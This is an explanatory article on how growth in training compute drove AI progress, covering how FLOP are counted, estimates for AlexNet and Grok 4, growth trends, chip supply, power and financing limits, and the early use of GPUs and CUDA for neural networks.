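# How growing compute turned AI from a research curiosity into a practical tool

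## What compute is and how it is counted

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Between 2010 and 2026, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about a trillionfold. Over the same years, AI turned from a research subject, known to outsiders mostly for winning contests, into a tool that people use for everyday work.

Many people who build AI think the growth of compute explains AI's progress. One of them is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and now heads Microsoft AI. In his April 2026 essay *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, he calls the growth of usable computation the "core driver" of AI's progress and adds that "everything else in AI follows this core fact". By his figures, training took about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations for early deep learning models and more than 10²⁶ for the largest models of 2025. His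 claim is worth checking because he runs an AI business and the same essay advertises Microsoft's own AI chip, the Maia 200.

We can count how much compute grew, but it is harder to establish whether that growth made models better, and whether better models made AI useful, because methods and training data improved at the same time. Suleyman's essay cites research suggesting that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early attempt to measure the growth in compute, lists algorithms and data alongside compute as the drivers of AI, and describes compute as the easy one to measure. That creates some risk of giving compute too much of the credit.

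### What a neural network calculates

The models are neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. For a photograph, the first list might hold the brightness of every pixel, and the last a score for each kind of object the picture could show. Each layer has many units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a separate weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as turning negative totals into zero. The weights are the network's parameters.

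Training sets the parameters. The computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass) and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then works from the last layer back to the first (the backward pass) to find how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger or smaller. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more examples. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that this method, backpropagation, could train networks with several layers (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). After training, the parameters stay fixed. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and it needs only the forward pass.

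Language models work the same way, after a program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. In training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Tokens are a bit shorter than words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained their models on 16.2 billion words of web text, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

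Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. A tiny layer with three incoming numbers and two units has six weights, which fit in a grid, or matrix, of two rows and three columns. To get the layer's output, the computer multiplies each weight by its incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes six multiplications and six additions. In practice the computer processes many tokens or pictures at once, so the input is also a matrix, and the computer multiplies one matrix by the other. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". The other steps, such as zeroing the negative totals, add little to the count because they happen once per unit, while the multiplications happen once per weight, and a unit may have thousands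 of weights. Graphics processors suit the work because they do thousands of small calculations at a time, and most of the products don't depend on one another.

### An amount and a speed

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. The compute used to train a model is the total number of FLOP performed. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s.

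People often confuse amounts of computation with speeds, partly because the abbreviations are so similar. Suleyman's essay uses "FLOPs" for amounts and "FLOPS" for speeds. Its *MIT Technology Review* version, *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (Suleyman, 2026), describes the trillionfold growth as growth in "training data" but gives the figures in FLOP, which measure computation rather than data. Some papers also use the petaflop/s-day, the amount of computation a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI compares it to the kilowatt-hour, which is also an amount found by multiplying a rate by a time.

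Chips usually do a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction, called a multiply-add. Some authors count this as one operation. *Estimation* counts it as two, which matches the way chip makers usually state their speeds. It sets out the counting rules of Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of AI models. Mixing up the two conventions doubles or halves every result. Epoch AI's rules also ignore how precise the numbers are. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although it is much less work for the chip, so a FLOP in a recent training run often represents less work than a FLOP in 2012.

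### The 6ND rule

For a language model, two numbers are enough for a decent estimate of training compute: the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in training, D. The compute C is then

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. The backward pass takes twice as much compute because each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. A layer can be written as Y = XW, where X holds the incoming numbers, W the weights and Y the output. When the backward pass reaches this layer, the computer has already calculated dY, which is how the loss changes with each number in Y. It then needs one matrix multiplication to calculate dW, which shows how to adjust the layer's weights, and another to calculate dX, which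 the backward pass needs to continue because X is the output of the previous layer.

| Step | Matrix multiplication | FLOP per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Y = XW | 2 |
| Backward pass, for the weights | dW = XᵀdY | 2 |
| Backward pass, for the layer before | dX = dY Wᵀ | 2 |

The ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped, which doesn't change the number of operations. All three multiplications are the same size, and together they take 6 operations per parameter per token. Updating the weights adds almost nothing, since it happens once for a large batch of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in 2020, and *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, derives it layer by layer.

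For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Inference skips the backward pass, so it takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 200 billion FLOP per token for this model. A thousand-token answer then takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, twice as much as a whole training run at the start of Suleyman's trillionfold growth. A model's total inference compute exceeds its training compute once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it trained on.

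The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer (the design behind most current language models) compares each token with others in the text. These comparisons use no parameters, and the compute they take per token grows with the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model, in a typical transformer they take as much compute as everything else only when the text has eight times as many tokens as the model has numbers to represent each token. For a large model with about 8,000 such numbers, that is roughly 64,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, the comparisons add only about 6% to the rest of the compute. The rule also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters. For these models, N should include only the parameters that are active for a given token.

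### AlexNet, counted twice

AlexNet, the network that set off the current era of AI, is old and small enough that anyone can check the arithmetic. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their adviser Geoffrey Hinton to recognise what photographs show. In 2012 they entered it in the ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses at which of a thousand labels was right for each picture. AlexNet missed on 15.3% of the pictures, and the runner-up missed on about 26%. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before then, and almost all of them did afterwards. Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games. A training run took five to six days.

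One way to count the compute is from the design of the network. A forward pass on one picture takes about 1.43 billion FLOP, and the backward pass brings that to three times as much. The training set had 1.2 million pictures, and the computer went through all of them 90 times:

3 × 1.43 billion FLOP × 1.2 million pictures × 90 passes ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The other way needs no knowledge of the network at all, only of the hardware. Each card had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, and five and a half days is 475,200 seconds:

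2 cards × 1.58 trillion FLOP/s × 475,200 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The second number is about three times the first because it is what the cards could have done at full speed, while the first is what the training required. Dividing the first by the second gives a utilisation of about 31%, which is the share of its peak speed that the hardware achieved on a real job. Chips fall short of their peak when their arithmetic units have to wait for data from memory or from another chip, or when the work doesn't divide evenly among them. A utilisation of about 30% is not unusual. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* reports 30% to 75% in tests of similar networks on single graphics processors, and in its counting rules Epoch AI treats 30% to 50% as typical of large training runs.

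The inputs hold up reasonably well. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of the field, lists 724 million multiply-adds for a forward pass, or 1.45 billion FLOP. OpenAI's calculation uses a rounder 0.75 billion multiply-adds. Depending on which figure is used, the total is between 4.6 and 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011) lists 512 arithmetic units and a clock of 1.544 billion cycles per second, which gives 1.58 trillion FLOP/s per card at one multiply-add per unit per cycle. The training time is the least certain input, since five days would put utilisation at 34% and six days at 28%. OpenAI's hardware count worked in the opposite direction, assuming 33% utilisation from experience to reach a total of 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

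The 6ND rule, however, badly underestimates AlexNet's training compute. With pictures in place of tokens, it would give about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a twelfth of the right answer. AlexNet is a convolutional network, so its early layers slide the same small grids of weights across the whole picture and use each weight hundreds of times. By the survey's figures, these layers hold only 2.3 million of the network's 61 million weights but do 666 million of its 724 million multiply-adds. In a transformer, most weights act once per token, so the two ways of counting should agree. EleutherAI, an open research group, sets the hardware's actual speed times the training time equal to 6ND. The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers offer both methods, PPC Land reported.

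Both counts cover a single successful run. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, which is long enough for about 66 runs of five and a half days. The whole project may therefore have used tens of times the compute in the usual figure. The contest entry also averaged the answers of several networks, but OpenAI's method counts only one. At the largest companies too, the final training run accounts for only part of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments.

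### From two graphics cards to Grok 4

Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 would take roughly 16 million years to do that much computation at the speed they achieved then.

That estimate is much less certain than the one for AlexNet, because it rests largely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million hours of H100 time and cost about $490 million. At the H100's peak speed, those hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the run would have needed a utilisation of 57% to match the compute estimate, which is somewhat above the usual range. Some of the work may have used 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak speed is twice as high, or the estimate may be off. Even for estimates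 it grades as "confident", Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, and for those it grades as "speculative", a factor of about thirty.

Grok 4 took about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet, so a factor of three makes little difference to the comparison. Suleyman calculates a trillion-fold increase because he starts from models that needed 10¹⁴ FLOP, several thousand times less than AlexNet.

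## How fast training compute has grown and what supplies the growth

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI compared the training compute of 15 prominent AI systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's self-taught Go program, AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. Over those five years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that until 2012 compute had doubled only about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate.

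Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months, as it had been doing in 2018. Carey had already asked that year, in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), how long such growth could last. By the available estimates, Grok 4, released in July 2025, took a few thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the 2018 rate would have implied about a hundred million times as much.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the measurement with 123 systems and found three trends instead of one.

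| Period | Models | Doubling time (uncertainty range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5x |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3x |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3x |

The large-scale models began with AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. Large companies trained them with about a hundred times as much compute as other models of the time. This helps explain the 3.4-month doubling time, because Amodei and Hernandez's short list began with ordinary systems and ended with large-scale ones. A single line through it captured the jump between the two groups as well as the growth within each. However, Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by intuition, found a statistical threshold to match afterwards, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

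Epoch AI, where Sevilla continued the work, dropped the distinction in 2024. With three times as many compute estimates, it tracked the ten largest models at any given time. Training compute for these frontier models grew 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024, but growth slowed to about 4.2x a year after 2018. One possible reason is that early experiments were small for the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs above about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and the size of the slowdown depends on which models are included. The 4.2x figure excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3x a year.

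For a while, training compute grew faster for language models than for the rest of the field because they started far behind. The largest language models caught up around mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and their compute then grew about 5x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the same figure for frontier language models since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. Its 90% confidence interval is 4x to 6x a year, which compounds over five years to between about 1,000x and almost 8,000x. From GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew about 4.3x a year.

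These figures may not describe 2026 well. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI reports only limited data on closed models after early 2025, and Grok 4 is still the largest training run in its records. If training compute kept growing 5x a year, the largest run in November 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4. No company has published figures confirming a run of that size.

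Suleyman's figure of trillionfold growth starts from models that were small even for 2010. Epoch AI records that an image-recognition network from May 2010 took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to train, while a Johns Hopkins University language model published four months later took 5.4 × 10¹⁶. If we compare only the largest training runs of each year, compute therefore grew at most about nine billionfold from 2010 to Grok 4.

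### Estimating what companies don't publish

For older systems, researchers can estimate training compute as they can for AlexNet, either by counting operations or from the hardware used. OpenAI did both where it could. For VGG, an image-recognition network from 2014, counting operations gave 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the hardware estimate was 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two estimates never differ by more than about 50% in OpenAI's published examples, but it aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, and within a factor of ten for systems from before 2012.

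Leading companies now often keep both the design and the training data of their models secret, so researchers look for evidence about the hardware, such as how much electricity it uses. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses the power use of the chips OpenAI probably rented to estimate that 1.9 GW corresponds to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of that many Nvidia H100 chips). The 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

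Researchers can check estimates of computing capacity against spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its capacity grew at a steady percentage rate from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during the year, the average was about 900,000, which gives 7.9 billion chip-hours at about $2 each. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply the same price. Where a company discloses nothing, researchers can use satellite images and building permits. For example, the cooling equipment outside a data centre indicates roughly how much electricity the chips inside can use.

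The size of a company's fleet limits how large its training runs can be, but the actual runs may be smaller. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI's whole fleet in late 2025 could have performed about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days. OpenAI could therefore have done a run on the 5x trend by 2026, but only if it had set aside most of its other work or trained for longer.

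### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute can grow through faster chips, more chips, longer runs or higher utilisation. Epoch AI fitted a separate growth trend to each of the first three, using the largest models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41x (1.36 to 1.48) | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50 to 1.91) | 41% |
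| Length of run | 1.53x (1.37 to 1.71) | 33% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. If two factors each double, the total quadruples, and each should get half the credit. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition: ln 1.41 is 0.34, ln 1.69 is 0.52 and ln 1.53 is 0.43, and each share is one of these numbers divided by their sum, 1.29. (The rounded shares add up to 101%.)

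The chip time developers pay for grew about 2.6x a year as they used more chips and ran them longer. This accounts for almost three-quarters of the growth in training compute, and faster chips account for the rest. The split fits OpenAI's 2018 view that growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, but it depends on the sample. Among only the five largest models at any time, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth, and if the data start in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6x a year.

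Multiplying the three rates gives 3.65x a year, but Epoch AI's direct measurement of training compute gives 4.17x. The two differ mainly because missing data means each trend comes from a somewhat different set of models. Companies may disclose which chips they used but not how many, or how many but not how long the run lasted. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures and multiplied the factors for each one, the product grew 4.27x a year, which was not significantly different from 4.17x in statistical terms. Utilisation may also have contributed a little, rising about 1.1x a year in the 22 models with estimates, but Epoch AI left it out because there were too few of them.

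### What the growth costs

If training compute grows 5x a year and each dollar buys 1.49x as much computing performance as the year before, spending has to grow about 3.4x a year (5 ÷ 1.49). That is close to the 3.5x a year that Epoch AI gives for growth in the cost of training.

The price figure also has problems. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose 49% a year on average, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But it barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. In 2023, a company that wanted five times as much compute therefore had to spend almost five times as much. The prices also include Nvidia's profit margin, whereas for the chips that Google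 and Amazon design for themselves, Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturers. This makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

The two estimates of annual spending growth, 3.4x and 3.5x, agree partly by luck. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the price trend in 2023. The price calculation also gives more weight to operations on longer numbers, while the compute figures count every operation equally. If compute grew between 4x and 6x a year, spending grew between 2.7x and 4.0x. Still, the two estimates probably wouldn't be this close if either were badly wrong. If costs rise 3.5x a year from Grok 4's $490 million, a frontier training run will cost about $6 billion in mid-2027 and $21 billion a year later.

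### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Longer runs are the first source of growth likely to run out. A company that starts training today is stuck with today's methods and mostly with today's chips, and if it waits, it can start with better ones. Suppose it wants to finish on a certain date with a fixed hardware budget. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of effective compute (compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods) proportional to

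L × e^(−gL)

The first term grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 each year. At those rates, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 per year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate. The interval around that estimate is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because nobody knows exactly how fast methods improve. If progress in methods speeds up, the best length gets shorter.

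Training runs for frontier language models have been getting about 1.4x longer each year since 2020. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024, trained for 72 days. On this trend, runs would reach the limit on their length around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Companies could make up the difference by adding chips faster, provided they can get them.

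### The supply of chips and who uses it

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. That is down from roughly 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Total installed capacity tripled in 2025, but its growth will slow towards 2.5x a year if sales keep growing at their current rate. Training compute can grow faster than that for a while as runs get longer. To keep growing faster after that, runs have to take a larger share of the world's chips or use them more efficiently.

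The largest training runs still use a tiny share of the world's AI computing capacity. Roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, enough for 140 billion chip-hours a year, and training Grok 4 used less than 0.2% of that. A single company has less room for larger runs. At 40% utilisation, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 2.8 billion H100-hours, or 18% of the hours OpenAI's whole fleet could supply in a year at its late-2025 size. OpenAI could otherwise use those hours for experiments or to serve customers.

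Epoch AI estimates what five leading developers used at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
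| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or a little under 40% of the 16 million in operation. The rest served purposes such as other companies' models, scientific work and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media users. The company that owns a chip is not always the one using it. Google owned about a quarter of all AI computing capacity, but about half of that went to its cloud business, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly everything they used.

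The leading developers can therefore grow faster than the chip supply for a few years by taking over capacity that others use now. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only slightly faster than the total.

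Anthropic shows how quickly a company with enough money can increase its share of the available compute. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from its competitor SpaceXAI. Such demand is probably one reason the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

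### Power, memory and money

The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 is Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its predecessor held the record in September 2024 with about 100,000. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

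A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have to commit now to the capacity they will use in 2028. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Building a site this large requires land, permits, construction crews and, above all, a large connection to the electricity grid.

Memory is another bottleneck. Each AI chip needs stacks of fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory, right next to its processor. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 were this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, rather than the processors themselves. By 2026, high-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024.

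Money has been easier to find so far. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capital investment in AI that year, which still would not be enough to meet demand. Five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on course to spend more on capital investment in the third quarter than their businesses earned in cash. Further growth would then depend on savings, shareholders and lenders.

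Lenders have been willing to finance this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that funds data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the building programme when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees much of the repayment on $30 billion of the loan. Most of this debt pays 5.75% interest. Investors demanded 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and which the borrower repays last.

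Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the evidence supports that for sums of this size. The deal is weaker evidence that much larger sums could be raised, because investors lent only 13% of the money without Broadcom's guarantee, and a supplier can guarantee only so much debt before lenders start to doubt its credit as well.

### The gap between China and the United States

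Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China has little trouble with electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how its enormous expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap. But it lacks chips because US export controls restrict its access to Nvidia's best products and to the equipment for making its own chips.

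Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is slower. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply these two gaps and expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

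Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts this at roughly 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, but it is closer to 5% of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents listed for Colossus 2 on Epoch AI's dashboard. The chips at Horinger use 170 megawatts, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, almost twice the figure for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Cheap electricity makes this power use affordable but doesn't ease the shortage of chips.

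### The 2024 projection to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
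| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays within each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Training Llama 3.1 405B used 27 megawatts, and the 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much compute. But chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would halve the power needed again, and the run would last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

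Since then, power for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. It expected the capacity of AI data centres in the United States to grow 47% a year, to about 30 GW by 2030. OpenAI's capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and the company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. By July 2026, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. Single sites are also on schedule to reach the 1 to 5 GW that the projection allowed for by 2030. The largest are now approaching 1 GW, and if the maximum size keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 GW around the end of 2028.

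Chip production looks sufficient as well. The projection allowed for a single training run on 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If that total kept tripling every year, it would reach 180 million by the end of 2027, though many companies would share them.

Training compute could grow more slowly and still reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. That target is 400 times Grok 4's training compute, which requires growth of about 3x a year. It is less clear who would pay for the later years. Epoch AI's publications differ in tone on whether the growth can last. Its November 2026 dashboard describes the trends as "set to continue through 2030", while Epoch AI warned in May that the growth of compute is unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

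Once the leading developers can no longer take capacity from others, quadrupling their compute every year would require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites a figure of over $1 trillion for that spending in 2027. Doubling from there would mean more than $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending levelled off, companies would still add better chips every year, but compute would grow much more slowly than it has since 2010.

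## How graphics processors and custom chips sped up neural networks

The switch to graphics processing units (GPUs) made the growth in training compute since 2018 possible, although faster chips account for only about a quarter of that growth. Until about 2009, most researchers trained neural networks on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. GPUs, which manufacturers built for video games, did the same work at least ten times faster. Chip makers have since redesigned GPUs around neural networks, and companies such as Google have built chips solely for neural networks.

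### Why a GPU multiplies matrices faster

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices produces a million numbers, each the sum of 1,000 products. No sum depends on another, so a chip with enough arithmetic units could compute them all at once.

A CPU has few arithmetic units because it is designed to finish one long chain of varied instructions as quickly as possible. Much of its area goes to caches, which hold recently used data, and to control logic, which decodes instructions and predicts which will come next. This circuitry uses a lot of energy. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the example of a phone processor that uses 250 picojoules to carry out an addition instruction, of which the addition itself takes 0.032 picojoules (Dally, 2023, *Hardware for Deep Learning*).

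Many arithmetic units in a GPU share the same control circuitry because they carry out the same instruction on different numbers. According to Nvidia's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide*, this leaves more transistors for processing data. The GTX 280, a graphics card from 2008, had 240 simple arithmetic units, while desktop CPUs of the time had two or four complex cores.

Memory can supply data to all those units fast enough only if the program uses each number many times. A multiply-add needs two new 32-bit numbers, or eight bytes. The GTX 280 could read about 100 billion bytes per second from its main memory, which is enough for 25 billion FLOP/s, or 4% of its peak speed of 622 billion. The program therefore copies a block of 32 by 32 numbers from each matrix into a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. It uses every number in the two blocks in 32 multiply-adds before replacing it.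 The main memory can then support 800 billion FLOP/s, which is more than the card can perform.

Each read from main memory also takes time. A CPU uses its caches to avoid this delay, but a GPU keeps thousands of calculations in progress and switches to another group whenever one is waiting for data.

### What CUDA changed

Early GPUs had separate processors for each stage of drawing a picture. Researchers using them for anything else had to store their numbers as images and write their calculations as drawing commands. Nvidia's GeForce 8 cards, from 2006, replaced the separate processors with one array of identical, programmable ones. According to the textbook chapter *Graphics and Computing GPUs*, this uniform array led to a new way of programming, which Nvidia released in 2007 as CUDA.

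A CUDA programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, in a language close to C. The kernel describes the work of a single thread, such as calculating one number in the output matrix. Launching it starts thousands of threads, each with an index that determines which number it calculates. The programmer groups the threads into blocks, and the GPU assigns each block to whichever part of the chip is free. The same program can therefore run on a cheap card with a few processors or an expensive one with many. *Scalable Parallel Programming* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008) describes this kind of scaling as the main challenge for software on parallel chips. Nvidia also supplied ready-made code for matrix multiplication, so many researchers didn't have to write the hardest kernels themselves.

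### Three early experiments

In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford University used a graphics card to speed up the training of deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that learns from unlabelled data. Published examples of these networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. Their paper, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, reports that a GTX 280 cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day.

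According to the paper's abstract, the GPU was up to 70 times faster than a dual-core CPU. The table gives the time each took to process a million training examples.

| Parameters | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 39 s | 12.9x |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2x |
| 37 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0x |
| 45 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6x |

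Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speed-ups to the GPU's efficiency with large matrices, but their timings show that the increase came mostly from the CPU becoming less efficient. Between the second row and the last, the network became 11 times larger and the GPU took 9 times as long, while the CPU took 42 times as long. The 100-million-parameter network also used many small matrices instead of a few large ones. For two smaller networks of that design, the speed-up was only about 10x.

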